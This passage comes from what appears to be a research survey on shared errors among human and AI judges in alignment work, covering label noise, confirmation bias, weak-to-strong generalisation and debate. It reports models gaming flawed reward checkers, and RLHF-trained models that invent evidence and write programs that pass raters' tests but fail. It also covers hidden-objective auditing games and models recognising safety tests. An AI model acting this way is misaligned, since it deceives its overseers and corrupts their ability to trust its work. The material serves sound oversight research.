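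Many of these errors followed a pattern. Every model was wrong on 51 items, though the models didn't always give the same wrong answer. About half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", which was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the whole sample. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The sample also deliberately included many items that divide people, so some "errors" are answers that nearly as many people chose as the one counted as correct.

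The nine models came from seven families, so using models from several companies didn't prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate them.

### What can expose a shared error

The developer needs information that doesn't come from the same judges, and the most direct source is a set of items with known answers. The developer collects votes on them as usual and counts how often the majority is wrong. If the majority is wrong on 2% of items, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one such item. If it is wrong on 0.5%, the sample needs 598 items for the same chance. The sample must include items on which judges agree, and it must be as hard as the real work. The easy questions that many projects use to catch careless raters aren't enough, because they can't show whether careful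 raters are right on harder items.

An answer key also allows a quick test for shared errors, which is to check whether voting helps. In Kohli's experiment, a typical model was wrong on 32% of items. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have been wrong on about 6%, but the actual majority was wrong on 28%. Standard methods for giving better models more weight closed at most 11% of the gap, even when given the correct answers.

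Developers can create known answers by planting errors. For task A, they can take a proof that a proof checker accepts and break one step. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version for alignment research, in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. But this method tests only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

**Better-resourced experts**, who might have more training, information or time than the raters, can stand in for an answer key. If a rater has three minutes to check a claim about a long story, someone who has read the whole story can check the rater. But experts can make the same mistakes as raters, so their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the experts would probably have made different mistakes.

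**Later outcomes** can settle some questions that neither group could answer at the time. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems that people solved after an AI model's training data ended, so that the developer knows the result but the model doesn't. This also works for human reviewers who haven't heard the result. It's much less useful for rare disasters, such as those in task C.

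### The dispute over robustness to noise

Some experiments seem to suggest that wrong labels barely affect neural networks. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on pictures, adding many randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. With 100 random labels per correct label, a network still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits.

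A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, while each wrong digit appeared about 10 times. The correct digit was still the most common label, by about one percentage point.

Noise of this kind slows learning. With 10 noisy labels per correct label, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, or 22,000 labels in total. With 50 noisy labels per correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in total. The total rose about 23-fold as the right answer's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 to 1/51. This is close to the 21-fold rise we would expect if the number of labels grows with the inverse square of that lead, as it did for random classification noise.

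Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favours particular wrong answers. They used 20 noisy labels per correct one and gradually made one wrong digit more common, until it was as common as the right digit. Accuracy barely changed until the two were almost equally common, and then fell to about 50%. They did not test what happens when a wrong answer is the most common. The noise also depended only on which digit a picture showed, so all pictures of the same digit were equally likely to get any given wrong label.

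By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks human raters make errors that are regular and easy to describe, so a learner that predicts ratings well will also learn to predict the errors. A powerful system that then maximizes its ratings will seek out the cases that people misjudge. Yudkowsky expects this to be fatal if the system is capable enough.

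The writer Zack Davis asked how this fits with the digit experiments. If a network can learn from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, why wouldn't biased ratings just make an AI system slightly worse? John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the experiments, as far as they are relevant at all, support Yudkowsky. On this account, the network learns how common each label is for a given kind of picture and outputs the most common one. Accuracy should therefore hold up until a wrong label overtakes the right one, and then collapse. (Davis and Wentworth conducted part of the argument through two invented characters, an optimist and a pessimist, so they may not personally hold every view they defended.)

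Another participant objected that labelling many 1s as 7s is also a regular, easily described error, yet it did little harm. This shows that regularity alone isn't the problem. A regular error does little lasting harm if it affects only a minority of the labels on each kind of item.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether the right answer gets the most votes on every kind of item. Rolnick and colleagues guaranteed this by design, apart from the final tie. Yudkowsky expects it to fail on some items, and the share of items on which it fails is the error floor. The digit experiments can't measure that share for human feedback, so we need experiments with real judges and known answers.

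### Judges who see the AI's answer first

One source of shared error is a wrong answer that every judge sees before starting. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants did the following:

1. They gave a probability for each answer.
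2. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and revised their probabilities. The researchers had told them that its answers were right most of the time, but not always.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

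Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person gave no better results than copying.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even on the 12 questions it got wrong. They moved further towards its answer when it was right, so the research had some value. But many took the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

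These were lay people working on specialised questions with an answer from a 2023 model. The sample of 12 wrong answers is also small. Experts thought that only 39% of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert find GPT-4's mistake. A lawyer would presumably have done better on the law questions. The result is a warning about judges who know less than the system they're judging, which is the situation alignment researchers worry about most.

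Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't ask the chatbot anything, and each extra turn of conversation came with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. This may be because harder questions lead to longer conversations, but it also fits a simple strategy in which people answer if they know the answer and otherwise trust the chatbot. That strategy can beat both the person and the chatbot even if the person never catches an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone.

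A developer can test whether an AI's verdict influences judges without needing an answer key. For each item, the developer shows the verdict to a random half of the judges and hides it from the rest. If 75% of the first group agree with the verdict but only 50% of the second group do, seeing the verdict raises agreement by 25 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show which group is right, and it can't detect mistakes that the judges would have made anyway. But if the effect is just as large when the developer plants wrong verdicts, the judges are deferring to the verdict rather than learning from it.

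### How optimisation changes the noise

So far, the items have stayed the same while people judged them. In training, the developer uses the judgements to change what the system produces, which can make rare errors common.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are wrong, but raters always prefer them to correct ones. The developer generates N replies to each question and keeps the highest-rated one. The kept reply is wrong whenever at least one of the N is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N.

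| Replies to choose from (N) | Chance that the top-rated reply is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 99% |

The chance of choosing a wrong reply would stay at 2% for every N if the ratings were unrelated to whether a reply was wrong, and it would fall as N grew if raters tended to mark wrong replies down. Here it rises with N because the raters mistakenly favour wrong replies.

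Few real errors will put a reply first every time, so the effect is usually weaker in practice. Still, an audit of ordinary replies would find an error rate of 2% and miss the problem, so the audit has to cover the top-ranked replies.

Training on ratings works similarly, though developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Davis and Wentworth disagreed about how much this penalty helps. Davis pointed out that a chatbot gets most of its abilities from predicting ordinary text, and that the penalty keeps it close to that starting point. In one experiment, people liked a chatbot's summaries best when it moved a moderate distance from its starting point, and less when it moved further. Wentworth replied that this experiment used human ratings as the final measure, so it couldn't detect summaries that people wrongly liked.

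The arithmetic of the penalty partly supports each of them. Suppose the chatbot originally produces a certain kind of reply with probability p. To produce only that kind, it must move a distance of at least ln(1/p) from its original behavior, measured by KL divergence. This distance is 3.9 for p = 2% and 20.7 for p = one in a billion. Training will move the chatbot that far if the extra reward exceeds the distance multiplied by β, the strength of the penalty. The penalty can therefore rule out tricks that the original chatbot would almost never try, such as threatening a rater. It gives much less protection against common faults that raters like, such as sounding confident or citing a source that nobody will check.

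In a controlled experiment, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals. A program checked each answer, and training reinforced the answers it accepted. The researchers knew the correct answers and built different errors into the program.

| Error in the checking program | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
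| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

Rejecting some correct answers did little lasting damage, because the models could learn to write correct answers in another format. Accepting incorrect answers gave them a way to earn the reward without doing the sum. When the program accepted near misses, the models had learned by about step 50 to get close enough that it accepted almost every wrong answer. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the models had little reason to improve.

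The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word in front of ordinary, correct working. With "python", they wrote something like computer code and made up its output, so they stopped doing the arithmetic.

Accuracy could collapse even when the program accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training. In one comparison, a program that accepted wrong answers on both sides of the correct one caused a stall, while a lopsided version with a lower error rate caused a collapse. The experiment used small models and artificial errors, but it shows that a low error rate before training doesn't make a judge safe to train on.

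Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long text by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from people with no time limit. In the second task, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. A full set of about 34 tests per problem determined whether the program worked.

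The researchers trained the models with automatic rewards that imitated human judgement. For the reading task, they tried a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

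| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. Raters put in at least as much effort after the models were trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at writing programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed on harder cases.

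The 70.2% average also implies that, apart from sampling error, most raters would accept the wrong output on at least 40% of these items. If the share were lower, the average couldn't reach 70.2% even if every rater accepted the wrong output on those items and half accepted it on the rest. Before training, the average was 46.7%, which is compatible with the majority being right on every item. On the reading task, training therefore seems to have turned many errors that a vote could correct into errors that it couldn't.

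In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious flaws. Training on the reading task cut each text from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. They estimated that this left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the text, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues trained a model themselves, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

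They then repeated the version with the general reward, using the full texts, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model and written-out reasoning but again cut the texts short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. So part of the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

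Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the criticism. They point out that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and say they wanted to imitate raters who don't have time to read a long text. The second reason is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should see too little text to find the answer.

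Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, and they retrained only one of the three versions. They also found that inputs were cut off in about a third of the programming problems, though they'd be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. The measurements of human raters still show that people can become much worse at spotting errors when a model learns to sound right, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The most plausible reading of both results is that training favours persuasion when the model can't find the right answer, or when the reward doesn't distinguish it from wrong ones. A developer can check for this by having the same experts assess outputs from before and after training. If raters' approval rises much faster than accuracy, the raters' errors are becoming more common.

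### Errors in AI-written alignment research

Persuasive errors would be especially dangerous in research on whether AI systems are safe. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why human reviewers may find errors harder to catch in AI-written alignment research than in human work:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
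- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.
- **Correlated work.** Copies of one model share weights and training data, so many papers may contain the same mistake.
- **Volume.** Agents can write far more than people can review carefully, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections.
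- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** Aligning a very capable system may require reasoning that no reviewer can follow.

The first reason has the best experimental support, since the arithmetic experiment involved the same process. Correlated errors can matter even more when someone combines the results. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. The last reason is about future systems, and nobody can test it properly yet.

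Jan Leike agrees about part of the problem but is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He still thinks automated alignment research can go ahead, because progress in several areas is measurable and researchers should be able to understand the work of an AI that is about as good as they are. They can also let agents try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and have the agents replicate them many times.

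Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, objected that fuzzy judgements run through the whole research process, from how an agent structures its code to which patterns it thinks are worth reporting, and that nobody could check them all. Leike replied that most of these judgements don't matter much. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, and thinks they can correct shared errors by changing the agents' instructions.

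Leike is probably right that most small choices are harmless, since a badly chosen plot rarely changes a safety verdict. But a few could matter a great deal, and reviewers don't always know in advance which ones. Human review corrects a shared error only if the reviewers don't share it too. Replication can show that a surprising result was a fluke, but if every copy of a model misinterprets an experiment in the same way, repeating the experiment won't reveal the mistake.

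The dispute over the paper by Wen and colleagues gives some support to both sides. The paper was alignment research written by humans, and its flaws got through peer review at a major conference. They came to light only when other researchers reran the code and noticed that the model kept giving the same letter. Human correction worked, but only after publication, so a developer who had relied on the paper in the meantime would have had no warning.

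There is almost no direct evidence about task C. To measure the error rate, researchers would need many bodies of safety evidence with known correct verdicts, and enough qualified reviewers to judge each one. The closest existing exercises are auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether other teams can find it. In one game, four teams investigated a single model. Planting an objective is a good way to create a known answer, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often reviewers would be wrong. A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

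Expert reviewers may be influenced by an AI's answer or a developer's conclusion, much like the participants in the confirmation bias experiment. Recchia and colleagues raise the possibility that judges deciding whether a powerful model is aligned may expect a yes because the model is so competent at everything else, or because their institution would prefer that answer. Reviewers of a company's risk report also usually know its conclusion before they assess the evidence.

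Researchers could test for this by giving two teams the same evidence and hiding the company's conclusion from one of them. If their verdicts differed over enough cases, that would show that the conclusion influences reviewers. Even if the verdicts matched, both teams could be wrong for the same reason, such as overlooking that a model had recognised its safety tests. Nobody knows how often a majority of qualified reviewers would reach the wrong verdict on task C, so developers have no measured error rate to use in a learning guarantee.

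## Check labels from weaker models and assisted judges

Alignment researchers expect to need judgements on work that people can't assess well. One approach is to train a strong model on a weaker judge's labels and hope that the model outperforms the judge. Another is to have AI systems help the judge. In both, the judge's overall error rate matters less than which cases the judge gets wrong.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

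Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small AI model in the place of the human judge. Their experiment, at OpenAI, had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, and have it label new items.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

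The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the teacher and the copy that the student recovers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the copy 90% and the student 75%, the score is 50%.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded confident predictions. Results were particularly poor on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which are the closest match to task B.

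A teacher that always gives its most likely answer labels the same item the same way every time, so its flip rate is 0 on the items it gets right and 1 on the rest. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that class-conditional and Tsybakov noise therefore cannot describe its errors, because nothing random corrupts the labels. As with unanimous judges, the label margin is 0.5 on every item, and a student flexible enough to copy the teacher will quickly learn its mistakes.

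The margin guarantees assume that the learner's class contains the majority classifier, which here is the teacher itself. A student that can't easily represent the teacher's mistakes may not learn them, and so may beat its teacher.

### One student that corrects its teacher and one that doesn't

Suppose people can write each invalid step in task A with any of ten letters for the unknown. Earlier training has made the student ignore the letter, so it gives all ten versions of a step the same answer. Two teachers are each wrong on 10% of invalid steps. The first accepts any step that uses the letter θ. The second ignores letters but accepts every step that divides by a quantity that might be zero, as one in ten invalid steps does.

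| On invalid steps | Teacher confused by θ | Teacher that misses division by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 10% | 10% |
| Where the errors fall | One version in ten of every step | All ten versions of one step in ten |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 10% | 0% |
| Student's error | 0% | 10% |

With the first teacher, the student disagrees with one label in ten if it calls a step invalid and nine if it calls the step valid, so it calls the step invalid and corrects the teacher. With the second teacher, all ten labels on a division step are wrong, and the student can match them without changing its other answers. A student that did pay attention to letters would copy both teachers' mistakes.

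Lang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. The student should give most items the same answer as their neighbours, which might be all their fluent paraphrases. The data must also have a property called expansion, which applies among items with the same true label. If the student gets a large enough share s of the correctly labelled items right, the neighbours of those items must include more than a share c·s of the items the teacher labelled wrongly. A consistent student then gets those wrongly labelled items right too.

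Let α be the teacher's error rate on this class, D the student's disagreement with the teacher, and N the share of items on which the student disagrees with some neighbour. If α is below one half and D and N are small enough, then

student's error ≤ D + α · (1 − 3c/2) + N · 2α/(1 − 2α)

Without expansion, the best general bound for a consistent student is D + α, which is 10% for the teacher that misses division by zero. For the teacher confused by θ, c is almost 1 and the bound is about 5%, although the true error is zero.

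Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a crude rule as the teacher. The rule labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used a language model's representation of the text.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
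| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error (a tighter version) | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. A student that only counted words could have put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and learned nothing beyond the rule.

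*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the helpful neighbours to items that contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a hard one that only the student can learn. The teacher labels such an item correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student learns from the label what the hard pattern means.

Expansion is hard to verify. Lang and colleagues needed the correct labels to identify the teacher's mistakes, and a language model to write paraphrases. They also had to search for the worst group of items by trial and error, so the true c may be lower than the measured one. Expansion may also fail for the mistakes that matter most in alignment. For example, a judge who doesn't understand why division by zero is a problem will accept a step that divides by zero, however it is worded.

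Burns and colleagues give two more reasons for caution about human teachers. Future models will probably represent human judgment in detail, which would make human errors easy to copy, whereas the students in the experiment may have had no ready-made way to represent a small model's errors. Those students had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

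### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

In the example above, the student's error fell by exactly as much as the student disagreed with the teacher: ten points with the first teacher and none with the second. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, build on a 2024 theorem by Charikar and colleagues that makes this a general rule for squared error:

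student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

All three quantities are average squared differences, and the disagreement is called the misfit. The theorem assumes that some rule in the student's class matches the target exactly, and that training finds the rule in the class closest to the teacher's labels. It also assumes that the class is convex, meaning that averaging two of its rules gives another rule in the class.

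The proof uses school geometry. It treats the class as a convex region that contains the target, and the teacher as a point outside it. The student is the point in the region nearest to the teacher. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the target must meet at a right angle or wider, because otherwise moving the student slightly towards the target would bring it closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the teacher to the target is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

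In the example of the teacher confused by θ, if the student predicts the probability that a step is valid, its best prediction for an invalid step is 0.1, the average of the teacher's ten labels. The teacher's squared error is then 0.10, the student's is 0.01, and their disagreement is 0.09.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the inequality to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Unlike ordinary training, their method measures the divergence between student and teacher in the opposite direction and averages the outputs of many small classifiers, because single classifiers don't form a convex class. In their experiments on language and image data, averaging 100 classifiers was enough for the misfit to track the gain well.

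Disagreement appeals to developers because they can measure it without knowing any correct answers. But they can't use it to check the assumption that the student's class contains the target. Suppose half of all steps are valid, and the first teacher labels them for a student that can't tell valid steps from invalid ones. The student's best prediction is 0.55 for every step. Its disagreement with the teacher is about 0.25, which looks like a large gain, but its error is also about 0.25, up from the teacher's 0.05. Something similar can happen when training cuts off text that a model needs to answer the question.

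### What the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what happens without that assumption, for students such as a linear layer on fixed features. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a remainder, which it filters out. For squared error and the simplest kind of linear student,

gain = the filtered part of the teacher's error − the error the student would make even with correct labels

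Two equally accurate teachers can differ greatly in how much they help a student. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether it can represent the largest component of the teachers' error. In a simulation with structured errors, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction.

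A developer can't tell from unlabelled data which case they are in. In another of their constructions, the teacher's labels depend partly on a feature that the student can't see. If that feature is part of the right answer, the student's error is 4.25 and the teacher's is 3.25, but if the right answer moves the opposite way, the student's error is 8.25 and the teacher's is 11.25. The items, the teacher's labels and the trained student are identical in both cases. Any method that uses only these will therefore be wrong at least half the time, in one of the two cases, about whether training helped.

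A modest number of correct answers can close the gap. The number needed to decide how much weight to give each teacher grows with the number of teachers, not with the size of the student. But all the experiments use synthetic data, and the theory assumes that the student's predictions are linear in its training labels, which isn't true of a fully retrained language model.

A more general result from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ties the student to its teacher from both sides. With errors and disagreement measured by KL divergence, and C a constant,

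|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C · √(disagreement)

The student can't be much better than its teacher unless the two disagree, but training on the teacher's labels reduces disagreement. Yao and colleagues therefore warn against training too long on weak labels. They prove a similar bound for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For yes-or-no questions, if the divergence between student and teacher is 0.01, their calibration errors differ by at most about 0.10. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will be overconfident too. In their tests with small models on preference data about harmlessness, better teachers produced more accurate students.

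Label refinement is meant to clean up a weak model's labels before the strong model learns from them. The developer shows the strong model some of the weak model's questions and answers, and asks it to write new answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a model that has several ways of responding, called concepts. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept. The strong model has to infer from the weak answers which concept the developer wants.

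If the model infers the wrong concept 10% of the time, then 10% of the new answers come from the wrong concept, and adding more questions doesn't reduce that share. Somerstep and colleagues prove that both refinement and direct training on weak labels generally stay biased in this setting. They also describe a procedure that converges on the right answers by mathematically undoing the mixing of concepts. Like the correction for lenient judges, it depends on information that a developer usually doesn't have. They call the procedure idealised and present it mainly to show that current methods can be improved.

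### Learning when to trust the teacher

Another option is to throw away the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a teacher's internal activations, taken as the teacher finishes its answer, to train a small network to predict whether the teacher's label is correct. They train the network on a dataset with known answers, apply it to a different dataset or a separate part of the same one, and keep only the labels with the highest scores.

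The table shows the accuracy of students trained on equal numbers of labels from each source. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task and models | Teacher | Untrained student | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
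| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7 → 8 | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The first row is the most impressive, since unfiltered labels barely helped and trusted ones did almost as well as correct ones. In the maths row, unfiltered labels had already produced most of the improvement, so the filter accounts for little of it. Filtering can also fall well short, as in the fourth row.

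Trusted labels beat correct ones at chess partly because the official solutions list one best move, and the teacher sometimes found another good one. Of the retained moves that the dataset counts as wrong, 66% led to a winning mate. But replacing these moves with the official ones lowered the student's accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain the advantage, because this student reached only 35.9% when trained on unfiltered labels for equally easy puzzles.

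Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each trained student became the teacher of a larger one. The final student, with 14 billion parameters, solved 48.2% of the puzzles.

Filtering lowers the share of wrong labels but doesn't make the remaining errors random. About 95% of the retained chess labels were right, but the other 5% could be scattered or all of one kind. If the teacher is wrong about division by zero and its activations look the same as when it is right, the filter will keep those labels. As with filtered preference pairs, any guarantee covers only the items that pass the filter.

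A developer can set the cut-off with a small checked sample from the new dataset. The method adds a safety allowance of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the error rate among the n checked items above the cut-off, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 200 such items and 95% confidence, the allowance is 8.7 percentage points, so to be confident that at most 10% of labels are wrong, the developer can find errors in only about 1% of the sample. In one test with a 10% limit, the chosen cut-off kept 16% of the labels, and their true error rate stayed below the limit. (The formula is for one cut-off fixed in advance, and trying many needs a larger allowance.)

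All this requires correct answers to questions in the same format, and the filter worked less well when the format changed. A proof checker can supply correct answers for Task A, but Task C has no set of verified verdicts to train a filter on.

### Debate, and errors in unknown places

A developer can give a weak judge an easier question instead of learning from its answers to the hard one. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and break the dispute into smaller and smaller parts until a person can settle one directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system says a function returns the wrong value, the other traces it line by line, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the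 rest of the code.

The person still has to answer the last question correctly. Asking several people corrects for random mistakes but not for shared ones, such as the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested that a debate could be designed around the assumption that judges are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. This assumption has the same form as the error floor for ordinary labels.

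Irving's protocol lets one debater exploit that uncertainty. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her.

1. Before the debate, the developer saves a copy of Bob that can say, for any question, whether to reject the judge's answer.
2. The developer draws questions from μ and checks that the copy rejects no more than a share ε of them.
3. During the debate, whenever the copy rejects a question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with whatever he likes.

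Bob will use this power where it hurts Alice most. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when she had an argument that survives errors on any share ε of the questions. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters, partly because the saved copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

Whether the assumption helps depends on which questions μ covers. Suppose people might face a million equally common questions, judges are wrong on 1% of them, and a debate can reach only 500. If μ covers the whole million, the assumption is true, but Bob may reject 10,000 questions. That is enough to cover all 500, so Alice can lose even when she is right. If μ covers only the 500, Bob may reject only five, and a careful argument can survive. But the judges must then be right on 99% of the questions that debaters choose to bring them. A dishonest debater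 has an incentive to steer towards the 10,000 that judges get wrong, so the judges could be wrong on all 500 even though they are wrong on only 1% of the million.

A reader objected that no experiment can measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. The reply suggested two approaches. One is to have larger teams with more expertise and time revisit a sample of questions, and see how often the answers change. The other is to choose ε by what the work can tolerate, raising it until debates stop producing useful results and then lowering it slightly.

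The first is a real check, but it misses any errors the experts share with the judges, and it works only if the developer can sample from the right μ. The second, which its defender conceded "isn't amazing", finds the largest error rate that a useful protocol can withstand but gives no evidence that the judges' error rate is lower.

### Stability and the label margin

Even with a perfect judge, debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong. Alice splits her claim into many smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. One of these is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, so her opponent, Bob, can't point to the flaw.

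Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate so that Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false claim. Instead, he gives a probability for each smaller claim. Alice, the prover, must then pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If the false claim could be any of 100, Bob can give each a 1% chance of being false, and Alice can't find a probability that is far off.

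But Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument. A valid proof with 100 steps falls if any step is wrong, so a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the whole. The protocol therefore needs Alice to have an argument that is ρ-stable. Take any distribution of answers in which each smaller claim differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The conclusion must then differ from the truth with probability at most

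ρ · ε

Here ε is any level of doubt about the smaller claims, and has nothing to do with the judge's error rate. The errors may be correlated in any way, since only each claim's own probability matters. (An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.)

In the paper's example, the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of the studies do. With 12 studies, eight are positive, and overturning two of those eight removes the majority. If the two are picked at random, each positive study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, while the conclusion is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4.

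The analogy with the label margin is exact when the conclusion is a majority vote. If each study counts as a judge and m is the margin by which the studies favor one side, then ρ = 1 + 1/(2m).

| Split between the studies | Margin m | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.40 | 2.25 |
| 67 to 33 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.05 | 11 |

The first difference between the label margin and stability is that the margin describes how judges split on one item, while stability describes how a conclusion depends on the claims beneath it. A proof can therefore be very unstable even when judges are unanimous at every step. If every step has to hold, ρ equals the number of steps, however certain each one is.

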